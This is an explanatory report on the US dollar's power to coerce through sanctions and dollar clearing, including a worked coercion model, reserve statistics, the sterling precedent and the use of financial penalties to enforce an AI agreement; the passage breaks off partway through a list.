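# Whether the financial leverage of the dollar will last through an economy transformed by AI

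## What is the dollar's financial leverage, and how strong is it today?

The US dollar is the world's most widely used currency outside its home country. Foreign firms price goods in it, foreign governments save in it, and banks from Lagos to Seoul borrow and lend it. Most dollar payments between banks end in accounts at banks that US law governs, even when neither the buyer nor the seller is American. The US government can therefore hurt a foreign bank, firm or state by cutting it off from those accounts, and the threat is often enough. "Financial leverage" here means this power to make others comply by threatening their access to dollar finance. (In investing the same phrase means borrowing to buy assets, which is a different matter.)

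The economist Robert Hodrick, in Freedom Frequency's *De-Dollarization and the Status of the US Dollar*, lists the main tools. The United States can freeze assets and bar banks from the Swift messaging network or from clearing payments through American banks. Washington has used these tools against Iran and Russia, among others, and some people hope they could also help enforce an international agreement on AI. How much they could do depends on the systems that carry payments between banks, so it helps to follow one payment through them.

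### One payment, from Jakarta to São Paulo

Suppose a food company in Jakarta owes an exporter in São Paulo $1 million for soybeans and tells its bank to pay. The bank keeps its dollars in an account at a larger bank in New York, its "correspondent". The Jakarta bank takes $1 million from the company's account and sends the correspondent an instruction through Swift, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries messages between banks but no money.

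The correspondent lowers the Jakarta bank's balance by $1 million and pays that sum to a second New York bank, where the São Paulo bank has an account. The payment goes through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, or CHIPS, a clearing house owned by large banks. The second New York bank then raises the São Paulo bank's balance, and the São Paulo bank credits the exporter. This last stage, the final transfer of balances, is called dollar clearing. The dollars stay in the United States throughout, even though the soybeans never enter the country.

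The payment comes under US law at the two New York banks, which must obey US sanctions on every payment they handle, whoever sent it. Their software compares the names in each instruction with the Treasury's lists, and if the exporter appears there, the bank must freeze the money or refuse the payment, depending on the sanction. The law also applies to people abroad who cause an American bank to violate sanctions, for instance by deleting a customer's name from the message. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving payments through New York for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

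Some dollar payments can bypass New York, but the options are limited. Two customers of the same foreign bank can pay each other dollars on that bank's own books. Hong Kong runs a local clearing system for dollars, but the bank at its centre, HSBC, has a large American business to protect. The United States needs European cooperation to have a bank expelled from Swift, which is subject to Belgian and European law, but it doesn't need that cooperation to have a bank's account in New York closed.

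### Making a foreign bank choose

None of this stops a customer who avoids dollars. If a sanctioned Iranian firm pays its suppliers in lira through a bank in Istanbul, no American bank handles the payment. Secondary sanctions close that gap by penalising foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party. The Treasury warns the Istanbul bank that if it keeps the Iranian customer, American banks will have to close its accounts in New York. The Treasury needs no authority over the Istanbul bank or help from Turkey, because its order binds only the American banks.

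The Istanbul bank then has to weigh the customer's business against its own access to dollars. Let *b* be the yearly profit from the customer, *D* the yearly profit from all the business that needs dollars, and *p* the bank's estimate of the chance that Washington carries out the threat. The bank does better to drop the customer whenever *p* × *D* is larger than *b*. If, for illustration, the customer brings in $5 million and dollar business brings in $500 million, any chance above 1% is enough, so the bank may give in even if it thinks the threat is probably a bluff. The same calculation explains why banks often turn away customers who aren't named in any sanction, because checking them costs more than they bring in.

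Banks that do little business in dollars can resist this leverage. In 2012 the US Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the US financial system for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun did little dollar business, so it had little to lose, and it went on handling Iranian oil money for years. A government that wants a payment channel outside the dollar can route the sanctioned business through a small bank and keep its large banks out of it.

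Even so, sanctions can cut a country off from foreign banks almost completely. At the end of 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which compiles international banking statistics, foreign banks had claims of $261 billion on borrowers in the United Arab Emirates and $127 billion on borrowers in Saudi Arabia. Their claims on Iran were $44 million, roughly a six-thousandth of their claims on the Emirates. European and UN sanctions account for part of that gap. Keeping banks away from a country is also much easier than changing its government's policy.

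### Which of the dollar's roles the leverage needs

Dollar dominance is a looser idea than leverage. It covers the dollar's lead in payments, borrowing, currency trading, trade invoicing and reserves, and the leverage depends much more on some of these than on others.

Payments matter most because the United States can block them at clearing. Prasad (2026), an economist at Cornell, finds from Swift's monthly counts that the dollar's share of payments has risen in the last couple of years. The share of China's renminbi peaked at 4% in 2023 and has since fallen to 3%. But those counts cover only payments that travel over Swift. Brookings' *The changing role of the US dollar* describes CIPS, a system China built in 2015 that combines messaging with settlement and lets banks bypass Swift, CHIPS and the dollar. The renminbi's true share is therefore probably somewhat higher than Swift's figure.

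The dollar's leverage also depends on its role in borrowing. A firm with dollar debts needs a steady supply of dollars to repay them, and a bank that loses its New York accounts may default on debts it could otherwise afford. Dollar credit to non-bank borrowers outside the United States grew by 7.3% in the year to March 2026, according to the BIS. Euro credit outside the euro area grew faster, by 12%, and the euro's share of such foreign-currency credit has risen from 22% to 28% since late 2022. Of the roles that support the dollar's leverage, borrowing is the one in which a rival has gained most clearly.

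Currency trading extends the dollar's leverage to some deals that begin and end in other currencies. A bank that wants to change rupiah into Brazilian reais will usually buy dollars with the rupiah and sell them for reais, because the markets for dollars are deeper. The deal can therefore pass through New York. Brookings expects banks to do this less as direct trading between the currencies of emerging economies gets cheaper.

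Invoicing adds to the dollar's leverage indirectly, because contracts priced in dollars are usually paid in dollars, though the parties can agree to settle in another currency. The data on invoicing are poor and old. The Federal Reserve's most recent full review, *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (Bertaut, von Beschwitz and Curcuru, 2025), still relies on averages for 1999 to 2019. There are signs of change since then. By mid-2024 China settled 27% of its goods trade in renminbi, up from 17% in early 2022, according to Chatham House's *US dollar dominance is both a cause and a consequence* (2024). Trade with Russia, which had few other options, probably explains nearly half of that rise.

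Reserves are the savings that central banks hold to make foreign payments and support their own currencies. The United States can use them directly as leverage only by freezing them, as it did with Russia's in February 2022. A secondary sanction on a commercial bank doesn't depend on reserves.

The newest figures for each role are below. The currency trading figures come from the survey that the BIS runs every three years, as cited in the St. Louis Fed's *The U.S. Dollar's Role as a Reserve Currency* (2026). The reserve shares come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported by the news site NEWSru.co.il in *Bank of America* (2026).

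| Role | Measure | Dollar | Euro | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Share of international payments over Swift, leaving out those within the euro area | about 59% | 14% | February 2026 | Prasad |
| Borrowing | Credit in the currency to non-banks outside its home area | $14.7 trillion | €5.1 trillion | March 2026 | BIS |
| Currency trading | Share of trades with the currency on one side (all currencies add up to 200%) | 89% | 29% | 2025 | St. Louis Fed |
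| Invoicing | Share of export invoices worldwide | 54% | no comparable figure | 2022 | Brookings |
| Invoicing, by region | Share of export invoices | 96% in the Americas, 74% in Asia-Pacific | 66% in Europe | 1999–2019 | Bertaut and colleagues |
| Reserves | Share of central banks' foreign-exchange reserves | 56.70% | 20.60% | June 2026 | NEWSru.co.il |

Bertaut and colleagues also combine several measures into one index of international currency use. The dollar has scored between 65 and 70 since 2010, with the euro at about 24 and the renminbi at about 3. The index measures dominance fairly well but leverage only roughly, because reserves make up a quarter of it and it leaves out payments and invoicing.

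### Reading the reserve share

The reserve share gets most of the attention, partly because the IMF publishes it every quarter, but it is easy to misread. The share is *D* / (*D* + *eF*), where *D* now stands for central banks' dollar holdings, *F* for their holdings in other currencies, and *e* for the price of those currencies in dollars. If *e* rises, the dollar's share falls even if central banks sell no dollars. For example, if $57 of $100 in reserves is in dollars and every other currency gains 5%, the remaining $43 becomes $45.15 and the dollar's share drops from 57% to 55.8%. Valuing both quarters' holdings at the same exchange rates removes this effect.

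Correcting for exchange rates has mostly made changes in the dollar's share of reserves look smaller. The IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) showed that exchange rates explained much of the apparent fall in the second quarter of 2025. Strohecker and Ranasinghe reported for Reuters that the adjusted fall was 0.12 percentage points. The share rose from 56.4% to 57.1% early in 2026, and a similar calculation in Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* reduced the rise.

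The latest quarter goes the other way. Between March and June 2026, the dollar's official share fell 0.48 points, from 57.18% to 56.70%. Bank of America analysts, as reported by NEWSru.co.il, removed the effects of both exchange rates and bond prices and got 56.24%, a fall of 0.94 points. Central banks bought about $220 billion of euro assets in those three months, but a weaker euro and lower European bond prices hid the scale of the purchases. They sold only about $8 billion of dollar assets on net, out of some $7.5 trillion, so they kept nearly all their dollars while putting new money elsewhere. One such quarter is thin evidence of a trend, though the analysts expect diversification to continue.

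The dollar's share of reserves has fallen over two decades. Bertaut and colleagues put it at 72% in 2001 and 58% in 2024, but the IMF has since changed its method and revised the series back to 2000, so those figures don't exactly match the new ones. *Are Central Banks Moving Out of Dollar Assets?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, traces the fall in dollar reserves to a handful of large holders.

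A further fall in the dollar's share of central bank reserves would not necessarily weaken the leverage. When a central bank swaps US government bonds for German ones, the commercial banks in its country still clear their dollars in New York and would lose the same business if the US cut them off.

Some of the dollars have also just moved between institutions of the same state. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that the growth in governments' foreign assets has shifted from central banks to state banks and pension funds, which hold at least as large a share in dollars. China's state banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets. The commercial banks among them keep around 70% of their offshore foreign-currency assets in dollars, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the latest year for which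 it has disclosed the figure. If anything, this shift helps Washington, because a commercial bank with dollar debts is a better target for a secondary sanction than a central bank.

Almost every country that issues a reserve currency joined the freeze of Russia's reserves, as Chatham House points out, so a government that moves from dollars into euros gets little protection as long as Europe and the United States act together. Gold held in the government's own vaults protects it better from a freeze, so the United States does lose some power when the dollar's share falls because governments are moving into gold.

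### What an AI agreement would ask of it

An AI agreement might forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, or to build systems with certain dangerous abilities. It might require the owners of large data centres to declare them and admit inspectors, and forbid members to supply chips to countries that stay outside. Any such rule needs a way to deal with violators. Financial penalties are an obvious candidate because they are stronger than a diplomatic protest but milder than a military strike, and because the machinery already exists. Banks screen payments every day, and a government can add a name to a sanctions list overnight. Advanced AI is also expensive, and a developer that buys equipment abroad, rents foreign data centres or raises money from foreign investors depends on many payments that others could block. The usual precedent is the long effort to restrain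 Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States used banks to put pressure on a project that it could not inspect at will.

Governments subject to the dollar's leverage already treat it as a separate complaint from the dollar's dominance. When the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, met in New Delhi in September 2026, they said little about abandoning the dollar but condemned economic sanctions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dollar Dominance Monitor*. Dominance and leverage can also change independently. The dollar could lose ground to the euro while a coalition of the United States and Europe keeps its power over the world's banks. It could also remain dominant while the most important AI projects run on domestic chips and state money, with no foreign payments to block.

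Whether the leverage will last depends on whether the dollar stays dominant as AI changes the economy and, if it does, whether that dominance still gives anyone leverage over AI.

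## How much of world finance must the United States control to keep its leverage?

The leverage the United States gets from the dollar depends more on what a bank cut off from dollars could use instead than on market share. A supplier with 60% of a market can have a strong hold over its customers or almost none, depending on whether they can buy elsewhere. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a country's power over a target as what the target would lose if it refused a demand and then had to do without everything the country controls. The paper estimates that loss for several dozen economies.

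Their main result is that power grows much faster than market share as the share nears 100%. If that is right, a small Chinese alternative could remove a good part of US leverage while the dollar stayed dominant by every usual measure. The result depends heavily on a couple of numbers that nobody knows well.

### What a target loses by refusing

Take the bank in Istanbul that Washington wants to separate from its Iranian customer. In the model the United States makes the bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer: comply and keep using American financial services, or refuse and lose them. Write *V* for the bank's profit with those services and *V*° for its profit without them, once it has rearranged its business as well as it can. Write *T* for the cost of doing what Washington asks. The bank complies as long as

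*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

A foreign bank will meet American demands only if doing so costs it no more than losing American services. Economists call this a participation constraint. If the bank earns *V* with American services and *V*° without them, the United States can make demands that cost it up to *V* − *V*°, and this gap is American power over the bank. Suppose the bank earns $100 million with American services and $80 million without them, so the limit is $20 million. If a better Chinese payment system raises the second figure to $90 million, the limit drops to $10 million, even if the bank never uses that system.

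The threat in this model is always credible, because each bank is so small that shutting it out costs the United States nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a mid-sized Turkish bank but less so for one of China's giant state banks, whose exclusion would also hurt American firms and investors.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) explains how a large country can make its threats stronger by tying separate relationships together. A firm has more to lose by defying Washington on one matter if it would be cut off from both dollars and American technology than if it would lose only one of them.

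### Why the alternatives are poor

A payment system is more useful to a bank the more other banks it can reach through it. Clayton and colleagues model this by making American financial services more productive as banks in every country use them more. Each country also has a home system, which improves only with use at home. When a bank moves its business to the American system, it improves that system for everyone else and leaves its own country's system smaller and worse. This raises *V* and lowers *V*° without anyone in Washington planning it.

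A planner who cared about the whole world would encourage banks to use the global system and support their home systems too, since both improve with use. The United States gains when banks use the global system, but strong home systems make its demands easier to refuse. In the model it therefore pushes foreign banks to neglect their home systems, and the world ends up relying on American finance more than is efficient.

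The process can also run backwards. When one country pulls out, the American system becomes a little less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. This has been called a "fragmentation doom loop".

### What happens to prices when the supply stops

To get from this story to numbers, the model needs two quantities. The controlled share, ω, is the fraction of a target's foreign supply of finance that a country or coalition can cut off. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily the target can replace one foreign supplier with another. When the coalition withdraws, the price of the target's basket of foreign finance rises by the factor

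(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 1.78 for finance, based on earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. With this elasticity, cutting off the controlled supply raises the price about 47-fold if the controlled share is 95%, and about 11-fold if it is 85%. For goods and other services, they use an elasticity of 6, and the price rises only 1.8-fold and 1.5-fold at the same shares. Control of a large share raises prices more when substitution is harder, so finance gives more leverage than most goods.

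The 47-fold factor is how much more a firm would have to spend on the few remaining foreign suppliers to get the same benefit as before. No bank's fees would rise by that much. The factor also covers only finance bought from abroad. Most countries buy most of their finance at home, and most of their spending isn't on finance, so the loss to the economy is far smaller.

### From the price to the loss

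The authors' formula for the loss (their equation 22) adds up a term for finance and a term for everything else. The finance term is

[β / (1 − β)] × *s* × [1 / (1 − ς)] × ln(1 − *f* + *f* × (1 − ω)^((ς − 1) / (σ − 1)))

Here *s* is the share of finance in all spending, and *f* is the share of that finance that comes from abroad. The elasticity of substitution between home and foreign finance is ς. The authors set it at half of σ, or 0.89, because they think home suppliers replace foreign ones less well than other foreign suppliers do. They set β, which governs returns to scale, at 0.8.

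Suppose that finance is 5% of spending and that 20% of it is foreign, which is close to the averages for 2019 (5% and 17%). With a controlled share of 0.95, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The price of foreign finance rises 47-fold.
2. Firms shift towards home suppliers, and the price of finance as a whole rises about 2.5-fold.
3. Finance is only 5% of spending, so total costs rise by 0.05 × ln 2.5, or about 4.5%.
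4. Firms in the model spend 80% of their revenue on inputs and keep 20% as profit, so profits fall about four times as much as costs rise, by 0.18 log points.

A loss of 0.18 log points (units of the natural logarithm) means profits fall by 17%. Profits are a fifth of national income in the model, so income falls by about 3.3%. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Controlled share ω | Price of foreign finance | Price of all finance | Loss of profits, log points | Fall in profits | Fall in income |
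|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | × 370 | × 4.6 | 0.31 | 26% | 5.3% |
| 0.95 | × 47 | × 2.5 | 0.18 | 17% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | × 19 | × 2.0 | 0.13 | 13% | 2.5% |
| 0.85 | × 11 | × 1.7 | 0.11 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 0.80 | × 8 | × 1.6 | 0.09 | 9% | 1.7% |

### Does a 10% alternative blunt the weapon?

Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coercion if an alternative provider has 10% of the market. In their 2026 article for the IMF's magazine, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, they add that the United States would lose the most leverage as a Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10%, and progressively less after that.

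The table supports the second statement. As the alternative grows from 1% to 10%, the loss of profits falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, but growth from 10% to 20% reduces it by only another 0.04. The paper also describes going from 90% control to 80% as "an enormous loss of power" for the coalition, but its own formula gives a fall of about a third. The price factor exaggerates the change because it leaves out the home suppliers.

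At 90% control, the target would still lose 2.5% of national income, about the size of a moderate recession. Whether it would accept that loss depends on what the United States demands. The Istanbul bank had reason to drop its Iranian customer if it thought the threat had more than a 1% chance of being carried out. If a Chinese alternative halved what the bank stood to lose, that threshold would rise only to 2%. A small alternative therefore does little to protect banks from demands that are easy to meet, such as dropping one chip dealer. It matters much more when the demand requires a large sacrifice, such as a government giving up its national AI programme.

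The steepness also depends on ς, the elasticity between home and foreign finance. If home suppliers are as good a replacement as foreign ones, so that ς equals σ, the formula gives a loss of 0.057 log points at 99% control and 0.051 at 90%. The loss is much smaller throughout, and the advantage of near-total control almost disappears, because a target that can fall back on its own banks has little need for a foreign alternative. In the paper's country estimates, this variant also lowers power, above all in finance. The paper acknowledges that with a σ of 2 or less, its usual assumption makes losses grow without limit as control nears 100%, and that a model with changing elasticities would be more realistic there. The curve is therefore least reliable near 100%, where it is most striking.

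A higher σ also reduces the losses. If σ is 3 instead of 1.78, and ς is still half of σ, the loss at 95% control falls from 0.18 to about 0.045. Economists have few good estimates of σ for finance, and it could change as new payment systems make switching easier.

In an interview with Singh (2026), *Matteo Maggiori on Geoeconomic Power & the U.S. Dollar's Role*, Maggiori said that if China's share of international currency use rose from 3% to 10%, a country the size of Russia or Brazil would have enough of an alternative. He thinks a renminbi share of 5% or 10% is far more plausible in the next five to ten years than a collapse of the dollar. But his 10% is a share of international currency use, while ω in the formula is the controlled share of one target's foreign supply. The model also lets the target buy as much as it wants from the remaining suppliers at the old price, when in practice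 those suppliers have to be willing to sell. A Chinese bank with accounts in New York faces the same secondary sanctions as a Turkish one, so the uncontrolled share should include only providers that would keep serving the target after Washington had threatened them as well.

Even with these doubts, finance is the obvious place for a worried government to start diversifying. According to a ratio derived in the paper, a coalition loses about 13 times as much power when a target moves a dollar of spending away from the coalition's finance as when it moves a dollar away from the coalition's goods. This figure uses the average shares for 2019. A government can therefore gain a lot of protection without giving up much trade.

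### The United States alone and with its allies

The United States alone controls much less of world finance than the dollar's dominance suggests. Clayton and colleagues calculate that in 2019 it supplied, on average, 22% of the finance that a country bought abroad. The United States and its allies together supplied 78%, and for many countries their share was above 80% or 90%. The allies in this calculation are the euro area, Britain, Switzerland, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and several smaller states. China supplied 5%.

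These shares show why allies matter so much. In the worked example, a country that lost only American finance would lose about 0.013 log points of profits. If only the allies withdrew, it would lose about 0.044. If the Americans and the allies withdrew together, it would lose 0.085, about 50% more than the two separate losses combined, because it could no longer turn to one group's banks to replace the other's. For the same reason, an ally with a large financial centre that left the coalition could damage American leverage as much as a new Chinese system of the same size.

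The country estimates below are in hundredths of a log point, which for small losses are nearly the same as percentages of profits.

| Target | Finance, US alone | Finance, US and allies | Everything else, US and allies | Finance, China alone | Everything else, China alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 4.6 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Singapore | 2.1 | 13.6 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
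| Mexico | 3.8 | 8.2 | 17.4 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.6 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Russia | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| India | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| China | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | – | – |
| United States | – | – | – | 0.1 | 1.0 |

China's power comes almost entirely from goods, and its finance matters much only in Singapore. Finance is a larger part of American power, and it matters far more than its 5% share of spending would suggest. Still, the paper's summary that American power "relies on financial services" is stronger than its estimates support. Of the 25 economies listed as targets of the full coalition, only the United Arab Emirates would lose more from the financial cut-off than from the loss of everything else.

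China is the hardest target. It buys so little finance abroad that it would lose only 0.6% of profits, or about 0.1% of national income, if the United States and all its allies withdrew their financial services. In 2019 China alone could do slightly more harm to the United States by withholding all its exports (1.0) than the United States alone could do to China (0.6). Together with its allies, the United States could do about four times as much harm to China as China could do to the United States.

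The Emirates and Singapore are the most exposed to a financial cut-off. This helps Washington sanction firms elsewhere, because both are financial centres where such a firm might look for another bank. Clayton and colleagues leave them out of the coalition and note that its power would rise considerably if Singapore joined. Given what the two countries stand to lose, their banks might well follow American orders even if their governments stayed out. Banks in allied countries can also comply when their governments disagree with Washington, as European banks did when they stopped financing trade with Iran because the United States demanded it. When the United States acts alone, the share it effectively controls is therefore probably between 22% and 78%, but the estimates don't show where in that range it falls.

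### What the estimates measure

"Finance" in these figures covers much more than dollar clearing. The United States exported about $200 billion of financial and insurance services in 2023, including $62 billion of asset management, $38 billion of credit cards and other credit services, and $25 billion of insurance. Electronic transfers of funds are only part of a $29 billion category that also includes securities lending. Clayton and colleagues suspect that control of international payments is more concentrated than control of finance as a whole, but they can't separate the two with the available data.

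The formula also weighs each service by what people spend on it. Clearing a payment costs very little, yet a firm that can't pay its suppliers may have to stop work. The estimates therefore probably understate the damage from losing dollar clearing for a target that depends on dollars, and could overstate it for one that can switch its payments to another currency. The trade data behind the estimates are also unreliable. Estimated American financial power is substantially higher when the figures are used as countries reported them, without the statisticians' corrections.

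The time horizon also matters. Clayton and colleagues describe the medium run, when a target has had time to find new suppliers but not to build a new financial system. They also assume that the target is too small to affect world prices. If a large economy had to move all its business to the few remaining banks, those banks would charge more and the loss would be larger.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, look at the short run instead. Using a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries, they simulate a halt in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies. Prices don't adjust, so buyers who lose a supplier compete for whatever other suppliers can spare. In the simulation, the United States is the stronger side against all 79 partners, and China against all but one. Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a break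 with the United States. Clayton and colleagues' figures for a cut-off of American exports to Mexico, including finance, imply a loss of about 2.6% of income. The two numbers measure different things, since the first includes Mexico's lost sales, but they fit the usual view that a cut-off hurts most at the beginning. Neither study covers the long run, when a target can build its own system, as Russia began to do after 2014.

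### Why restraint can preserve power

Governments that expect the United States to use its leverage fully have a reason to stay out of its financial system from the start. Suppose a country would earn 100 a year by using American finance, or 75 by staying out and building up its own system. If it joined and then lost access, it would earn only 60, because it would have neglected its own system. Once the country has joined, the United States can therefore make demands that cost it up to 40 a year, leaving it with 60. A government that expects demands that large will stay out and earn 75, and the United States will get nothing from it.

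Now suppose the United States can bind itself to take no more than 10. The country joins and keeps 90, and the United States gets 10, so both do better. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a country in the position of the United States gains by committing to take only a small enough fraction of what others earn from its system. They interpret the IMF and the World Trade Organization partly as ways for a dominant power to restrain itself and so keep others inside its network.

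In the simplest version of the model, a United States without such limits drives every other country out completely. Nothing like that has happened, even after more than a decade of heavy sanctions. Governments don't expect Washington to take everything, and building a rival system is slow and expensive. There is better evidence for the milder version, in which each new use of this leverage encourages other countries to prepare an alternative. China has built CIPS, India has its own messaging system, and Europe is working on a digital euro partly to depend less on American payment firms.

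The commitment also has to be believable, and the authors think both Washington and Beijing have become less bound by rules in recent years. Maggiori told Singh that if countries know they will keep their access unless they do something like invade a peaceful neighbour, the threat gives them little reason to leave. But if the United States uses the threat against close allies or in ways that look arbitrary, he said, they have a strong reason to leave.

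An AI agreement could fall on either side of that line. If its members agreed in writing beforehand which violations would bring a financial cut-off and who would judge them, a government that meant to comply would have little to fear from staying in the dollar system. If Washington made up the rules as it went along and applied them mainly to its commercial rivals, each cut-off would give other governments another reason to build an alternative to the dollar system, which would weaken later cut-offs.

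## How long do dominant currencies last, and what do forecasters expect of the dollar?

The world has replaced its leading international currency only once in the past two centuries, when the dollar took over from sterling. Any estimate of how long the dollar will last has to rely on that one case, and economic historians disagree about when it happened. Some put it in the 1920s, others after the Second World War. The date matters because the American economy had already outgrown Britain's by the late nineteenth century. If sterling led until the 1940s, a currency can stay dominant for half a century or more after another economy overtakes its own. But if the dollar had caught up with sterling in the 1920s, it did so only about ten years after the United States set up its central bank.

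### How the dollar overtook sterling

Before the First World War, central banks held almost no dollars. *The rise and fall of the dollar* (Eichengreen and Flandreau, 2009) cites estimates that sterling made up 64% of known foreign-exchange reserves in 1899, with about 15% each in Paris and Berlin. By 1913 sterling's share had fallen to 48%, but the French franc gained what sterling lost, largely because Russia borrowed in Paris and kept balances there. The United States had no central bank until the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, and federal law kept nationally chartered banks from opening branches abroad. American merchants often financed their own imports through London.

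The First World War disrupted London's lending and left much of Europe in debt to the United States. In *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, and the rise of the dollar*, Flandreau and Eichengreen (2010) date the dollar's advance in trade credit to the war and the years just after it. Much of this credit took the form of acceptances, short-term IOUs that banks guarantee and investors buy. Investors want acceptances only if they can resell them easily, and the Federal Reserve made that possible by regularly buying them. Deliberate policy therefore contributed to the dollar's rise, as did the size of the American economy.

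The usual date for the dollar overtaking sterling in reserves long rested on 1960 estimates by the economist Robert Triffin, who put sterling's share at about 80% in 1928 and about 70% in 1938. Triffin didn't explain his figures, and central banks then rarely published which currencies they held. Eichengreen and Flandreau collected data on reserves from central bank archives for up to 18 countries, which together had roughly three quarters of the world's foreign exchange. In the four countries with unbroken records for the 1920s (Italy, Norway, Spain and Switzerland), the dollar passed sterling around 1924. In a group of nine countries, it did so between 1924 and 1926. By 1929 the dollar and sterling together made up 97% of the reserves in the sample.

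The lead then changed hands several times. The Bank of France, which held about half of the world's foreign exchange, bought so much sterling in 1926 and 1927 that sterling briefly regained the lead around 1928. The dollar led again in 1929. When Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and sterling lost value, many central banks sold both pounds and dollars and bought gold. Foreign exchange fell from 36% of total reserves in 1929–30 to 8% in 1932. After the United States devalued the dollar in 1933, sterling led in the remaining foreign exchange reserves, helped by countries with close political ties to Britain.

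The dollar overtook sterling in other markets at about the same time. Chitu, Eichengreen and Mehl (2012), in *When did the dollar overtake sterling as the leading international currency?*, find that it had done so in international bonds by 1929, and they credit mainly the growth of American financial markets.

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, and the archives have gaps. The reserve sample leaves out Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, which held only sterling, so the dollar's lead in the 1920s was probably narrower than the sample suggests. Still, the archival figures are much better than Triffin's guesses. They show that an established currency can lose its lead within about a decade once a rival has good enough markets, that two currencies can share the top position, and that a currency can regain a lost lead.

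### Sterling's long retreat

*The Dollar's Dominance* (Schenk 2026) dates the changeover from sterling to the dollar to the years after the Second World War. This fits the archival figures if the dollar's lead in the 1920s counts as a temporary takeover. There is sharper disagreement about why sterling then lingered for another three decades.

At the end of 1945 Britain owed £3.7 billion in sterling, most of it war debt, and had gold and dollar reserves of only £620 million, so it could not have paid if all its creditors had asked for dollars. In *The decline of Sterling*, Schenk argues that sterling's decline took thirty years because other countries also wanted to avoid a collapse. Foreign central banks lent to Britain, and Britain guaranteed the dollar value of their sterling reserves. British policy also helped the dollar. When the Treasury restricted the use of sterling to finance trade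 between other countries in 1957, London's banks switched that business to dollars.

*Zombie International Currency* (Avaro, 2024) reconstructs the reserves of nine Western European countries and 22 members of the sterling area, a bloc of mostly Commonwealth countries and colonies that pegged their currencies to the pound. From 1952 onward, sterling made up less than 10% of the Western European countries' reserves, counting gold. In the sterling area, it made up more than 60% until 1967. Avaro attributes the gap to coercion by British officials, who threatened members with trade restrictions, exchange controls and frozen assets if they sold sterling without permission. Countries that managed to leave the area quickly moved their reserves into other assets.

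Members did get freer trade with Britain in return for keeping most of their reserves in pounds, according to Schenk's *The sterling area 1945-1972*. But trade explains only part of the difference in Avaro's statistical tests, and the colonies had no choice. The idea that sterling was retired in an orderly way also looks weaker than it did. *Managed decline* (de Bromhead, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a study of the agreements that Britain signed with sterling holders between 1968 and 1974, found no coherent plan to wind the currency down. When officials had a choice, they usually tried to keep foreign holdings of pounds up.

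Sterling's slow decline is therefore a poor guide to how long holders who are free to sell a weakening currency will keep it. Western European central banks had largely given up sterling within seven years of the war. The United States can pressure some governments that hold dollars, but it doesn't manage the reserves of an empire, and it can't order China to keep its dollars.

### War, debt and alliances

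Two world wars caused much of the shift from sterling to the dollar. The first made the United States a major creditor, and over the two wars, Avaro notes, Britain went from the world's largest creditor to its largest debtor. Nobody has seen a leading currency lose its position in peacetime, so there is no precedent for how long that would take.

Debt hurt sterling in a way that doesn't apply directly to the dollar. Britain had promised a fixed exchange rate, so every holder who swapped pounds for dollars drained its small reserves, which gave it a strong reason to stop holders from converting their pounds. The United States has made no such promise since the 1970s. A central bank that wants to sell its dollars has to find a buyer, and if many want to sell at once, the dollar falls. The United States can't run out of reserves the way Britain could, though it may have to pay higher interest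 to attract new lenders.

Alliances can lead foreign governments to keep holding a currency when the economic case for it is weak. In *Mars or Mercury?*, Eichengreen, Mehl and Chitu (2017) compared the effects of security (Mars) and of trade and finance (Mercury) on reserves held before 1914. They estimate that a military alliance raised a currency's share of the partner's reserves by 30 percentage points. In 1967, West Germany's central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold while Washington was debating whether to bring American troops home. NBER's *The Geopolitics of International Currency Choice* (2018) reports that countries relying on American protection today hold more of their reserves in dollars.

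The 30-point figure is probably too high for the present. Few reserve currencies and few alliances existed before 1914, and in one of the most important pairs, France and Russia, the effect of the alliance is hard to separate from that of the French loans. Studies of more recent reserves usually find no clear effect of alliances after accounting for trade, economic size and currency pegs. Eichengreen and colleagues also estimate that US long-term interest rates could rise by up to 0.8 percentage points if the United States withdrew from its security commitments, assuming that governments changed the mix of their reserves but not the total.

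A break between the United States and its allies would probably reduce financial leverage more than it would reduce the dollar's share of reserves, because Clayton and colleagues estimate that the allies supply most of the finance the coalition could withhold. An ally that stopped enforcing American sanctions would take its banks out of the coalition even if its central bank kept all its dollars.

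### How borrowing, saving and pricing reinforce one another

Dominant currencies persist partly because each use makes the others more attractive. *Banking, Trade, and the Making of a Dominant Currency* (2021), by Gita Gopinath and Jeremy Stein, gives the best-known version of this argument. An Indonesian city where many imports are priced in dollars can illustrate the feedback loop.

1. A household buys petrol, phones and bread made from imported wheat. If the rupiah falls, all of these get dearer. A savings account in dollars protects the household, so it accepts a lower interest rate on dollars than on rupiah.
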